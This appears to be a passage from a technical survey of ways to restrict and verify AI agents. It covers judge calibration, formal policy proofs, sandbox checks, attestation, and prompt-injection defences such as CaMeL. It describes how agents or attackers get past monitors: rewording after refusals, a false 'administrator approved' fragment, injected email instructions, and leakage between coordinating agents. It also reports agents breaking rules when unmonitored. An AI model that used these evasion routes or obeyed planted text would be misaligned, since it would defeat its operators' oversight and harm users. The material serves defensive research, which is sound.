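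One of Ray's experiments used 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. The cases in each pair differed only in the source of the instruction behind the call, which was the user in one and untrusted tool output in the other. When shown the source, a judge model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, so supplying the source helps only if the judge can use it.

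A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, missed 15% of the violations in a small set of tool calls that Ray assembled, but 46% of the attackers' goals in the benchmark AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% in both cases. An operator therefore can't assume that the miss rate in a product's description holds for P1.

### What the rates mean over many calls

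Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are forbidden, and the gate has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 2%. Then the operator should expect

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 misses and 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false blocks.

The lower rate produces far more errors because permitted calls are so much more common. The gate correctly blocks about 9.5 calls, so a person who reviews its refusals finds about 21 false alarms for every real violation and could easily conclude that the gate is always wrong. The gate misses only half a violation on average, but if each of the ten violations has an independent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is still 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

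Repeated attempts make this worse. With *H* independent forbidden attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If a gate stops 95% of forbidden calls and its misses are independent, an agent that attempts 20 forbidden calls has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

The formula fits twenty unrelated violations better than one agent trying twenty times. If the agent resends the same email and the judge always gives the same text the same score, every attempt has the same result, and the chance that one gets through stays at 5%. If the agent rewords the email after each refusal, it may arrive at wording that scores lower, and the chance could be well above 64%. Knowing only that each attempt has a 5% miss rate, an operator can only place the chance between 5% and 100%. The operator can narrow that range by ending the task after two or three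 refusals, which limits *H*.

### The statistical certificate

An operator who wants a stated limit on misses can calibrate the threshold. Ray uses a standard method called conformal calibration. The operator collects *n* forbidden calls, has the judge score them, and picks a target δ for the chance that a run of *H* steps includes a miss. The threshold is the score in position

⌊(*n* + 1) × δ / *H*⌋,

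counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 forbidden calls, a target of 5% and a single step, the position is 100 × 0.05 = 5. The gate then blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest forbidden call. If the next forbidden call comes from the same source as the sample, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that it lands below the fifth position is at most 5 in 100.

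The method assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but it does require the forbidden calls in actual use to resemble the sample. Its guarantee holds on average over many possible samples and runs, so an operator can draw an unlucky sample that yields a poor threshold and still hold a valid certificate.

If the position rounds down to zero, the method sets the threshold so low that the gate blocks every call. That gate still satisfies the certificate because it has no misses, and the certificate doesn't limit false blocks. This happens when the sample is too small. Avoiding it requires at least 19 forbidden calls for a 5% target on a single step. For a run of 20 steps, the target for each step is 0.25%, which requires at least 399. Calibrating on whole runs instead of single calls removes the factor of 20, but then the operator needs a collection of runs that resemble the agent's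 future ones.

Ray tested the method with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Each calibration used half the data, which included only 17 or 18 of the attackers' goals. With so few examples, a 5% target requires blocking everything, and all 23 judges did. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of the attackers' goals, but the margin of error extended to 26.4%, so the data don't confirm that it met the target.

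These figures are probably worse than an operator would see, since the judges received bare instructions without the calls or the history behind them. On Ray's own set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6.4% and falsely blocked only 3%, though that set is small and its violations may be unusually clear. The two results suggest that a certificate can bring few false blocks or be nearly useless, depending on how well the judge distinguishes violations from permitted actions in the particular cases, so an operator should never report a certificate without its false-block rate.

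### Why tests without the gate can mislead

An easy way to evaluate a gate is to record an agent working without it and count how many of the recorded calls the gate would have blocked. This assumes that the agent would have proposed the same calls with the gate in place, but a refusal changes the model's next input and so may change what it proposes.

Ray makes the problem precise with two hypothetical agents that each take two steps and behave identically without a gate. If a gate blocks the first step, one agent continues harmlessly, while the other may propose a new violation. A gate that must catch every violation has to block the second agent again, but not the first. Recordings made without a gate are the same for both agents, so no amount of such data can show how often a gate will have to block.

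By the same reasoning, a gate can make use of its own past refusals. Ray computed the best possible gates for a 5% risk in a small invented model where the agent retries after a refusal. On average, a gate that remembered the earlier score blocked 0.55 permitted actions per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for a gate with a single fixed threshold.

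To test with a real model, Ray ran a small agent, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, through 949 AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. The agent ran once without a gate and once with each of two judges in front of its tools.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
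| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks because it blocked most actions, harmful or not. On the office tasks, which made up more than half of the total, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. Neither result is strong evidence about current models, because the agent failed about three in four tasks even without restrictions.

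Ray then repeated the 389 tasks on which attacks could succeed and compared the results task by task. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that refusals lead the agent to try other approaches. That explanation is plausible but not proven. Without any gate, the same 389 tasks produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second, so some of these differences would have appeared even if nothing had changed. Running each task several times under each condition would separate the effect of refusals from the variation between runs.

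### Why the certificate fails against an attacker

Calibration relies on future violations resembling the sample. Accidental violations may well resemble it, but an attacker has an incentive to produce violations that don't. The attacker can often change the text the judge reads without changing the action.

Ray measures the damage with a robustness margin η, the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can achieve with a limited change to that text. If calibration promised a risk of at most δ over *H* steps, the limit under attack becomes

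min(1, δ + *H* × η).

If δ is 5% and there are 20 steps, a margin of one percentage point raises the limit from 5% to 25%. A margin of five percentage points raises it to 100%, at which point the limit guarantees nothing.

Measured increases in the miss rate were much larger. Ray added the same short fragment, falsely claiming that an administrator had already given approval, to each of the 35 attackers' goals. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed somewhat fewer, but the change was within the range of chance. The test used only one text, so a judge that withstood it might fail against another.

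An operator could restore the certificate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ / *H* − η. This requires a proven upper limit on η that is smaller than δ / *H*, but experiments with particular texts give only lower limits. Ray lists how to prove an upper limit as an open problem. If an attacker can make forbidden emails score like ordinary ones, a threshold can catch every forbidden email only by blocking everything.

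None of this applies to P2 or P3, whose checks don't consult a judge. If an operator can replace part of a judge's work with such a check, for instance by keeping the list of approved recipients short, that protects against attackers more than any recalibration of the judge would.

### From calls to harm

Even the exact guarantee for P2 covers only calls to `transfer`, whereas the operator cares about money. Schneider described the same problem for a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The proof holds only if the monitor's definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and he warned that some might lie "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent could also send a message through a script, a second tool with a similar effect or a permitted website that accepts uploads.

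*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same reservation about its own proofs. Its soundness theorem assumes that every relevant effect passes through the monitor, so the theorem doesn't apply if an agent acquires a tool that bypasses it. A monitor also can't enforce a rule about effects it doesn't observe. For newly acquired tools, the paper's remedy is a sandbox whose only exits lead through the monitor, similar to Brooker's design.

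Even if every action were checked, some harmful actions would break no rule. The assistant could pay a plumber's $400 bill today and again tomorrow, with both payments within the daily cap. It could also send a wrong figure for the tax return to the user's accountant, who is an approved recipient. A rule against duplicate invoices would deal with the first case, but enforcing a rule against wrong figures would require knowing the right ones. Permitted actions can also combine to produce a forbidden result, as in the database email example.

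Refusing a call can also do harm, which the theory omits by design. Ray assumes that a blocked call has no external effect, so blocking is always the safe choice. If the assistant has already sent an insurer $400 today and the gate refuses another $150 for the home policy, P2 holds, but the house may be uninsured by morning. An operator's rule can keep the assistant from overspending, but no gate can guarantee that the premium gets paid.

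## Verifying that a restriction is correct and in force

An operator who tells a customer that the assistant can't pay anyone more than $500 a day is making three claims:

- The written policy expresses what the operator intended.
- The software applies that policy correctly.
- This deployment runs that software on every route the assistant could use to act.

Any one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true. The operator might have meant $500 as a daily cap but written it as a limit on each transfer. The gate might apply a daily cap but leave out transfers that the bank hasn't confirmed yet. Or the policy and the gate might both be right while a script on the same laptop uses the bank key to pay the plumber without going through the gate. A proof can establish much of the claim about the software, but not what the operator meant or what is running on the laptop today.

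### Turning a written policy into formal rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into formal rules before a gate can apply them exactly. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a language model drafts these rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People then inspect the draft and go through the policy clause by clause, checking that every rule about changing data that can be enforced from the record of tool calls alone has at least one formal counterpart. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for an airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for a set of file and document tasks.

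One airline rule requires the agent to check that no flight on a reservation has been flown before cancelling it. In formal terms, every cancellation *c* needs a check *c′* such that

*c′* ≺ *c* ∧ reservation(*c′*) = reservation(*c*) ∧ result(*c′*) = "none flown",

where ≺ means "comes before". Each part matters. Without the middle condition, a check on one reservation would permit the cancellation of another. Without the last one, the agent would have to make the check but could ignore the answer, and cancel a trip the passenger had already taken. Both faulty versions are valid formulas, and a tired reviewer could easily accept either.

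Later proofs don't expose such a mistake, because they start from the faulty formula. Soteria has the agent write a plan before it acts, and the automated verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. A monitor checks each tool call against the same rules during the run, and the evaluation counts violations of those same rules. If the condition about the result were missing, Dafny would approve a plan that ignored the answer, the monitor would allow the cancellation, and the evaluation would report full compliance.

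That limits what Soteria's main result means. In tests by He and colleagues, Soteria achieved 100% compliance with four models on all three benchmarks, while no alternative exceeded 93%. The 100% figure holds by construction, as LeanGuard's count of zero violations did. He and colleagues also report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing their results, which suggests that the clause-by-clause review had missed some errors.

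The airline tasks come from τ²-bench, whose score doesn't depend on Soteria's formulas, so it can reveal some of the remaining errors. Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks. The other 12% failed even though no formal rule was broken. The model may have made mistakes in those tasks, or a rule may have been wrong, and someone would have to read the failed runs to find out.

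Soteria also needs a formal description of each tool, stating what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. If a tool returns something that contradicts its description, Soteria aborts the run, because the proofs about the plan relied on that description. This check catches only errors visible in the tool's result, so it would miss a payment tool that returned a correct receipt but also emailed a copy to a stranger.

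A correct proof about a plan doesn't make the agent follow the plan. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues tested agents with verified plans but no monitor. GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 12 times and Gemini 3 Flash 22 times, and adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero. The plan is still useful for rules about what must happen later, which a gate that checks one call at a time can't enforce. One such rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and looks for unmet obligations when the agent finishes.

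Another way to catch translation errors is to write down the policy's most important consequences separately, in short, easily checked sentences, and prove that the full policy implies them. Sistla and colleagues did this for Tether, the gate that marks sensitive files and passes the marks on to copies. Their policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, and they proved seven statements about it, including that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start, and that no data reaches a server on the blocked list. The proofs hold for sequences of any length.

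A language model helped to write these proofs, but the proof assistant Lean checks every step, so a flawed proof fails. If a statement is false, the model can search for a sequence of actions that breaks it, which gives the policy writer a concrete case to fix. But people choose the statements and the labels, and a theorem about secret data does not protect a payroll file that nobody has labelled as secret.

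### What Tether proves and what it assumes

Tether is a good example of how far a proof about the software can go. It handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes don't yet reach the real files, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy.
2. It records the system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, send data and so on.
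3. It translates the system calls into a short vocabulary of eleven actions, such as copying a file or uploading one.
4. Its policy engine decides whether the actions are permitted. Tether then keeps the changes and releases the requests, or discards both.

The proofs concern the fourth step. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's refusal, and that no rule can get around a policy the author has marked as required. They also proved that rule order makes no difference, so an operator can't lose a restriction by rearranging the rules, as can happen when somebody moves a list from Claude Code to Docker's software. Finally, a refused action leaves the engine's record of labels and privileges unchanged. Lean runs the same definitions that the proofs cover, which removes the risk that a programmer makes mistakes when turning a proven design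 into code.

A comparison in the same study shows why the policy and the software need separate evidence. Sistla and colleagues gave the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode their rules, word for word, and explained the notation. The classifier missed 37 of the 344 recorded attacks that Tether traced and stopped. Counting only those attacks favours Tether, but both used the same policy, and the classifier applied it inconsistently, sometimes reaching different verdicts on the same run.

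Tether assumes that the rest of the process works correctly, including the operating system's kernel, the tracing of system calls, the temporary file layer, the proxy, and Lean's compiler. The weakest assumption is that the translation in the third step is correct, because programs can move data in many ways and Tether has to recognise each one. If it overlooks a way of copying a file, the copy carries no mark. The engine then follows its rules correctly and allows the upload, so every theorem about the engine still holds.

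Sistla and colleagues tested the translation in two ways. They generated random chains of file operations for which they knew the correct decision and labels, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and checked whether Tether's decision and labels matched. They also had an AI agent attack the whole system on ten tasks, trying to send out or change a protected file. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps they found. Those gaps were in the tracing, so proofs about the engine could not have revealed them.

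The prototype also isn't ready for use as a product. It decrypts secure web traffic only for servers the researchers imitated, so inspecting real traffic would need another component. An operator can set Tether to block the databases and background processes it can't trace, but that doesn't help with the runs that depended on the meaning of some content, which made up 28.2% of one benchmark and 22.1% of the other.

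A language model proposed the policy's rules. The researchers tested them on runs from the benchmarks and had the model revise them repeatedly until they stopped blocking too much harmless work. Tether's low false-block rates may therefore not carry over to tasks that weren't used in this tuning. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux.

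### Whether the deployment is actually restricted

A correct policy and a correct gate protect nobody if the gate isn't running. In December 2026, GitLab published a guide to checking this for the sandbox around its automated agents, which uses Anthropic's open software, the Sandbox Runtime. Three conditions have to hold:

- The image, meaning the package of files from which the job starts, contains the Sandbox Runtime.
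- The session runs on a runner, a machine set up for automated jobs.
- The job can create namespaces, the Linux feature that gives a program its own separate view of users and files.

If any of these fails, GitLab runs the job anyway by default. The log contains a warning, but the job can contact any server its runner can reach. The agent finishes its task as usual, so neither the result nor the settings page would alert the operator. To notice the failure, somebody has to read the log of a job that succeeded, which people seldom have a reason to do.

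GitLab's reference page *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a setting that stops a job with an error if the sandbox can't start. An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on by ticking "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". The setting was added in version 19.6, while the sandbox itself has been generally available since 18.8. It covers every project in the group, and a project can't turn it off in its own configuration.

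GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation in one case, when a project uses its own image or a setup script. The setting looks for a command called `srt` inside the job, and such a project determines which program runs under that name. The check therefore confirms that a command called `srt` is present, but not that it is the genuine sandbox. An operator who needs the guarantee could forbid custom images and setup scripts, or control who may change them.

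Another reason to check setup scripts is that they run before the sandbox starts, and therefore outside it. According to GitLab, a script runs with the access token of whoever started the agent, not whoever wrote it. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can therefore influence what happens under a colleague's identity. GitLab reads the file only from the project's main branch and advises requiring a security reviewer to approve every change to it.

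A firewall on the runner is a useful second barrier because it doesn't depend on anything inside the job. If the sandbox fails to start, the firewall still limits which servers the job can contact. The operator has two independent barriers to verify, and the agent could reach an arbitrary server only if both failed.

### Testing the deployment from inside

Sandbox Probe, a test by the guide's author, has an agent run two fixed scripts inside the sandbox and post their output. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results, so a model's mistake can't turn a failure into a pass. The first line of the report shows whether the sandbox is active. The script determines this by checking that the sandbox's settings exist and trying to write to a forbidden folder. In the standard image, the script runs with full administrator rights, so ordinary file permissions wouldn't stop the write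 and a refusal points to the sandbox.

The probe makes 14 checks of the settings, the files and the network. Some confirm that permitted actions work, because a broken network connection would pass any test that only checks for blocking. All 14 gave the expected result in October 2026 under both of GitLab's network modes, and again in November under one of them. The two modes gave different results for `example.com`, which a project had added to its own allowlist. The sandbox permitted it only when the group let projects extend the rules, so the project's file alone doesn't show whether a server is allowed.

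GitLab lists what the probe can't test. The standard image has no folder of login keys, so the probe can't check that the sandbox blocks access to one. Traffic to the machine itself and to private network addresses doesn't go through the proxy, so the probe doesn't cover it. The proxy returns the same message for every blocked server, so the probe can't identify which rule blocked it. The test project deliberately used no custom image or setup script, so its clean results don't extend to the projects for which GitLab makes its exception. GitLab also notes that access tokens stay available inside the sandbox, so an agent could still misuse a token at a permitted server even if every probe test passes.

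### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose an operator makes *n* independent attempts at forbidden actions and none gets through. If each attempt had a chance *p* of getting through, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. With ten, the exact formula gives a bound of about 26%, so a gate that lets through one forbidden action in four could still pass all ten. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 clean tests.

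At a rate of 1%, an agent that attempts 100 unrelated forbidden actions in a year has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If one of the 300 tests gets through, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the operator then fixes the gap and reruns the same 300 tests, a clean result mainly shows that the fix works on known cases, so restoring the 1% bound requires a clean run of 300 new tests.

The tests also have to be independent. Sending the same $600 transfer to an exact gate 300 times counts as one test, because the gate always gives the same answer. Running the GitLab probe every night would be worthwhile, because the image or the settings might have changed, but a month of clean results is no evidence about servers the probe never contacts. Tether's record of 344 blocked attacks would give a bound of about 0.9% if the attacks were independent. However, 199 of them come from a benchmark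 that repeats four kinds of attack in different settings, so they provide much less information than 199 unrelated attacks would.

The bound applies only to attempts like those tested. In Sistla and colleagues' study, the auto mode classifier, with its default rules, missed 2.1% of attacks on one benchmark and 13.1% on the other. An operator who had tested it only on the first would have underestimated its miss rate on the second by a factor of six. Attackers also will not draw their attempts at random from a test set. Tests are therefore most useful where no proof is available, such as for the judge behind P1 and for the deployment itself.

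### What an outsider can confirm

The operator can run these tests and read its own settings. A customer, auditor or regulator usually can't, and has to rely on evidence that the operator supplies or permits. The hardest problem for them is ruling out a second deployment. An operator could show everyone a well-restricted assistant while another copy with the same access to the bank runs without restrictions, either deliberately or because a developer started it for a test and forgot it.

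| Evidence | What it can establish | What it reveals | Could it miss a second deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the recorded agents did | Prompts, tool calls and project names | Yes, if the other agent doesn't write to the log |
| Inspection | The policy and settings on one system on one day | Almost everything on that system | Yes, because the operator chooses the system |
| Independent audit | An auditor's conclusion within an agreed scope | Much to the auditor, little to anyone else | Yes, although an auditor can look for one |
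| Hardware attestation | Which program a particular machine is running | A fingerprint of the program | Yes, on any machine that nobody asks about |
| Confirmation by the receiving service | The limit on an account, for every agent that uses it | The limit, and perhaps the transactions | Only if the other agent uses a different account |

A long log of refused and permitted calls gives an outsider some reason to think that a gate was running. GitLab's *AI Governance*, which introduces a beta dashboard, describes such a record. For each session of GitLab's own agents, the record includes the developer's prompt, the model, the tools it called and the project it changed. The operator can download an unalterable copy for an auditor, but the copy reveals a lot because prompts often contain business details.

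The dashboard can also cover outside agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which run on developers' own computers, but somebody first has to run a setup command. An agent on a computer without this setup presumably leaves no trace in the log, so the log could be incomplete even if it is protected from changes. Cursor and Codex sessions also arrive only every 30 minutes.

**Inspection and audit.** Direct inspection can show what the gate would do with a call nobody has tried yet, which logs can't. It is also the most intrusive method. An allowlist alone can reveal a company's suppliers and internal server names, so few operators would show it to every customer. An independent auditor can examine such material in confidence and publish only a conclusion, but customers must then trust the auditor's skill and independence. An auditor can also search for a second deployment by comparing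 the known agents with the company's cloud bills, its list of issued credentials and the bank's records. A careful search makes a hidden deployment less likely but can't rule it out, and the auditor's conclusion becomes less reliable over time once the audit ends.

**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can compute a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key built into the chip. An outsider compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of a version that somebody has already examined. The operator doesn't have to reveal the data the program handles, and the check can run every hour instead of once a year. The outsider has to trust the chip's maker. The fingerprint needs to include the policy, because otherwise a genuine gate with an empty list of rules would pass. Attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so other machines could send the bank requests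 from unchecked software unless the bank refuses requests that arrive without attestation.

**The receiving service.** A cap at the bank applies to every payment from the account, so the bank's confirmation of P2 also covers payments by a forgotten test copy or any script that has the key. The bank only has to answer yes or no, so the customer learns little about the operator's systems. However, the confirmation doesn't cover any account the operator may have at another bank.

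### Evidence for each action

All of these methods examine the restriction in general. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) instead proposes collecting evidence for each important action, as institutions do with doctors and financial officers. A pharmacist filling a prescription for a controlled drug needs proof of certain facts, such as a valid licence, but doesn't study the doctor's reasoning.

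In this design, the agent has no authority to carry out actions the operator has designated as high-risk. To request one, it declares the action to a central hub, which issues a random identifier and a list of facts that must be confirmed. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources, each tied to that identifier and valid only for a short time. The hub checks the signatures, identifier and expiry times, and confirms that no statement is missing. It then applies a fixed policy and either carries out the action itself or gives the agent a narrow permit for it.

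To publish new software, for example, an agent would need separate statements that the tests passed, that at least two people approved the change, and that a security scan found no serious flaws. For the plumber's payment, an operator could require the supplier database to confirm the account number and the bank to confirm how much the assistant has already sent today. The agent carries these statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys.

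The hub records each decision in a log. Every entry includes a fingerprint of the entries before it, so changing an old entry makes the later ones inconsistent. An outsider with access to the log can check the signatures and reapply the policy to confirm that the hub decided correctly. The outsider should also keep a copy of a recent fingerprint, since an operator with full control of the log could otherwise rebuild it from the beginning without detection.

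This is stronger than an ordinary log because the evidence for each decision comes from several parties, not just the operator. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges most of the method's limits. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but the statement may be false. A fact can change between the check and the action. The policy may be wrong, and an agent can pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each properly approved. Collecting several statements for every action takes time, so the method suits a few serious actions better than routine ones. The paper describes a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how well it works.

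A second deployment could still bypass the hub if it had its own password for the production servers. The design prevents this only if the servers refuse all changes except those that come from the hub or carry its permits. An outsider should therefore check the service that receives the action, as well as the hub, to see whether any other credential would work.

No receiving service can give similar confirmation for P1. A mail provider can list the recipients of the assistant's emails, but to decide which emails contained personal data it would have to read private messages and use its own fallible judge. A customer can reasonably expect, at most, an auditor's report that tests the operator's judge on a fresh sample of emails and gives the miss rate, the false-block rate and the number of forbidden emails in the sample. If the sample contains only ten forbidden emails, catching all ten is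 weak evidence that the miss rate is low.

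## Attackers who steer the agent through what it reads

The email assistant reads messages from anyone who knows the user's address. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker. The attacker needs neither a password nor access to the harness. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named the attack after SQL injection, an older database attack that also relies on software mixing trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person talks a model into saying something embarrassing. In a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and may never notice the attack.

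### From planted text to a tool call

An attack on the assistant goes through four steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant opens the inbox, and the harness adds the email to the context.
3. The model reads the user's request and the attacker's text together. It may take the attacker's text for part of its job and propose a tool call that serves the attacker.
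4. The gate compares the call with the policy and allows or refuses it.

The third step works because, as Willison puts it, models can't reliably weigh instructions according to where they came from. The gate in the fourth step has a similar limitation, because the tool name and arguments it receives can be identical whether the user or a stranger prompted the call. Even FORGE, which tracks what the agent has read, doesn't establish why the agent proposed a call, because Palumbo and colleagues deliberately treat the agent as a black box.

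Suppose the planted email asks the assistant to send the payroll data to a stranger, and the model proposes doing so. The stranger isn't on the list of approved recipients, so the gate blocks the email. However, nothing has detected an attack. The log shows a blocked email, as it would if the assistant had picked the wrong address by mistake, and the planted text is still in the context when the model proposes its next step.

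If the planted text leads the assistant to send a false message to the user's accountant, who is on the list, the gate allows it. Palumbo and colleagues say that an unsafe action the policy permits falls outside their guarantee, and the same limit applies to every gate in the earlier sections. Whatever the attacker writes, a restriction limits the damage to what the permitted actions can cause, but the attacker can still exploit any of those actions.

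### Filtering the planted text

An alternative is to remove the planted text before the model reads it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including several such filters. They first used the fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, then had a model rewrite them with no feedback except whether an attempt had succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that flags suspicious sentences for removal, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. PIGuard also removed text the agent needed. With the stronger model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, completion of harmless tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

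Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

Ma and colleagues also found that attack success depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside material. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, while "do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the action itself open. With PIGuard in place, rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases of the first kind and 54.2% of the second. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference is plausible. If the user has told the agent to follow a document, an instruction in that document looks like part of the user's request, so a filter that searches for instructions has little basis for singling it out.

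### Never all three at once

Willison advises changing what the agent can do. He warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

The email assistant has all three from the start. A single tool can also supply them all. Willison's example is a GitHub tool server that could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes. Users can also end up with all three without noticing when they combine tools from several suppliers, and no single supplier can stop them. The third ingredient is especially easy to overlook because any tool that can make a web request can send data out. This is the reason for the network limits described earlier.

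Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may do at most two of the following: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. Meta illustrates the rule with an email agent much like the one in this example.

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What an attacker could still try |
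|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Writing from a trusted sender's account |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs without the user's real inbox or bank account | Misusing an agent that holds nothing of value |
| Outward action | It emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Getting a false message to a trusted recipient |

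The second version is the safest but would be useless to most people. The third is the most practical and is essentially P1's list of approved recipients, so an assistant can satisfy Meta's rule and still send the accountant the false message.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. If planted text leads the assistant to pay a bill the user doesn't owe, no private data is stolen, so Willison's combination doesn't describe the attack. Meta's rule covers it because a payment changes something and a bank account is a sensitive system.

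An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate. Restoring that ability would give the agent all three properties at once, because text from the internet is still in its context.

If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, either a person's approval or another reliable check. This exception is the weak part of the rule. Meta acknowledges that approval suits background jobs badly and that users may confirm warnings blindly, and Anthropic's tests of approval prompts suggest that blind confirmation could happen often. Neither Willison nor Meta reports measurements, so the case for both rules rests on reasoning about how the attack works.

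### Making the plan before reading: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but prevents untrusted text from choosing its actions. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber the amount on his latest invoice:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, transfer that amount to the plumber.
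2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, and the planning model doesn't read them.
3. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. This model can't call any tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a policy.

If the invoice contains a request to email the payroll data to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot send email. The program contains no step for emailing the data to a stranger, and nobody can add one now. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. The untrusted data may determine which of the program's branches runs, but every branch was in the program from the start.

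The plan alone doesn't protect the values that pass through it. If a false invoice stated $450 instead of $150, the program would transfer $450. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) stresses that separating the models doesn't by itself prevent such manipulation. CaMeL's fourth step is meant to prevent it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and the policies are small programs that check these labels. Someone still has to write these policies, which could, for instance, refuse to email a value to anyone not allowed to read it.

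Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the plan without such policies. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. Shumailov, one of the researchers, also worked on CaMeL.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
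| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its result, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The benchmark's attacks may be too weak for it, and a large public competition produced successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

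The few attacks that succeeded in the third column all had the same cause. The coordinator put text from an untrusted source into its message to another agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted text as an instruction. The system as a whole broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent had followed them. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this gap if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their extension splits each message into two parts: an instruction that must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of values that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

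### What CaMeL costs

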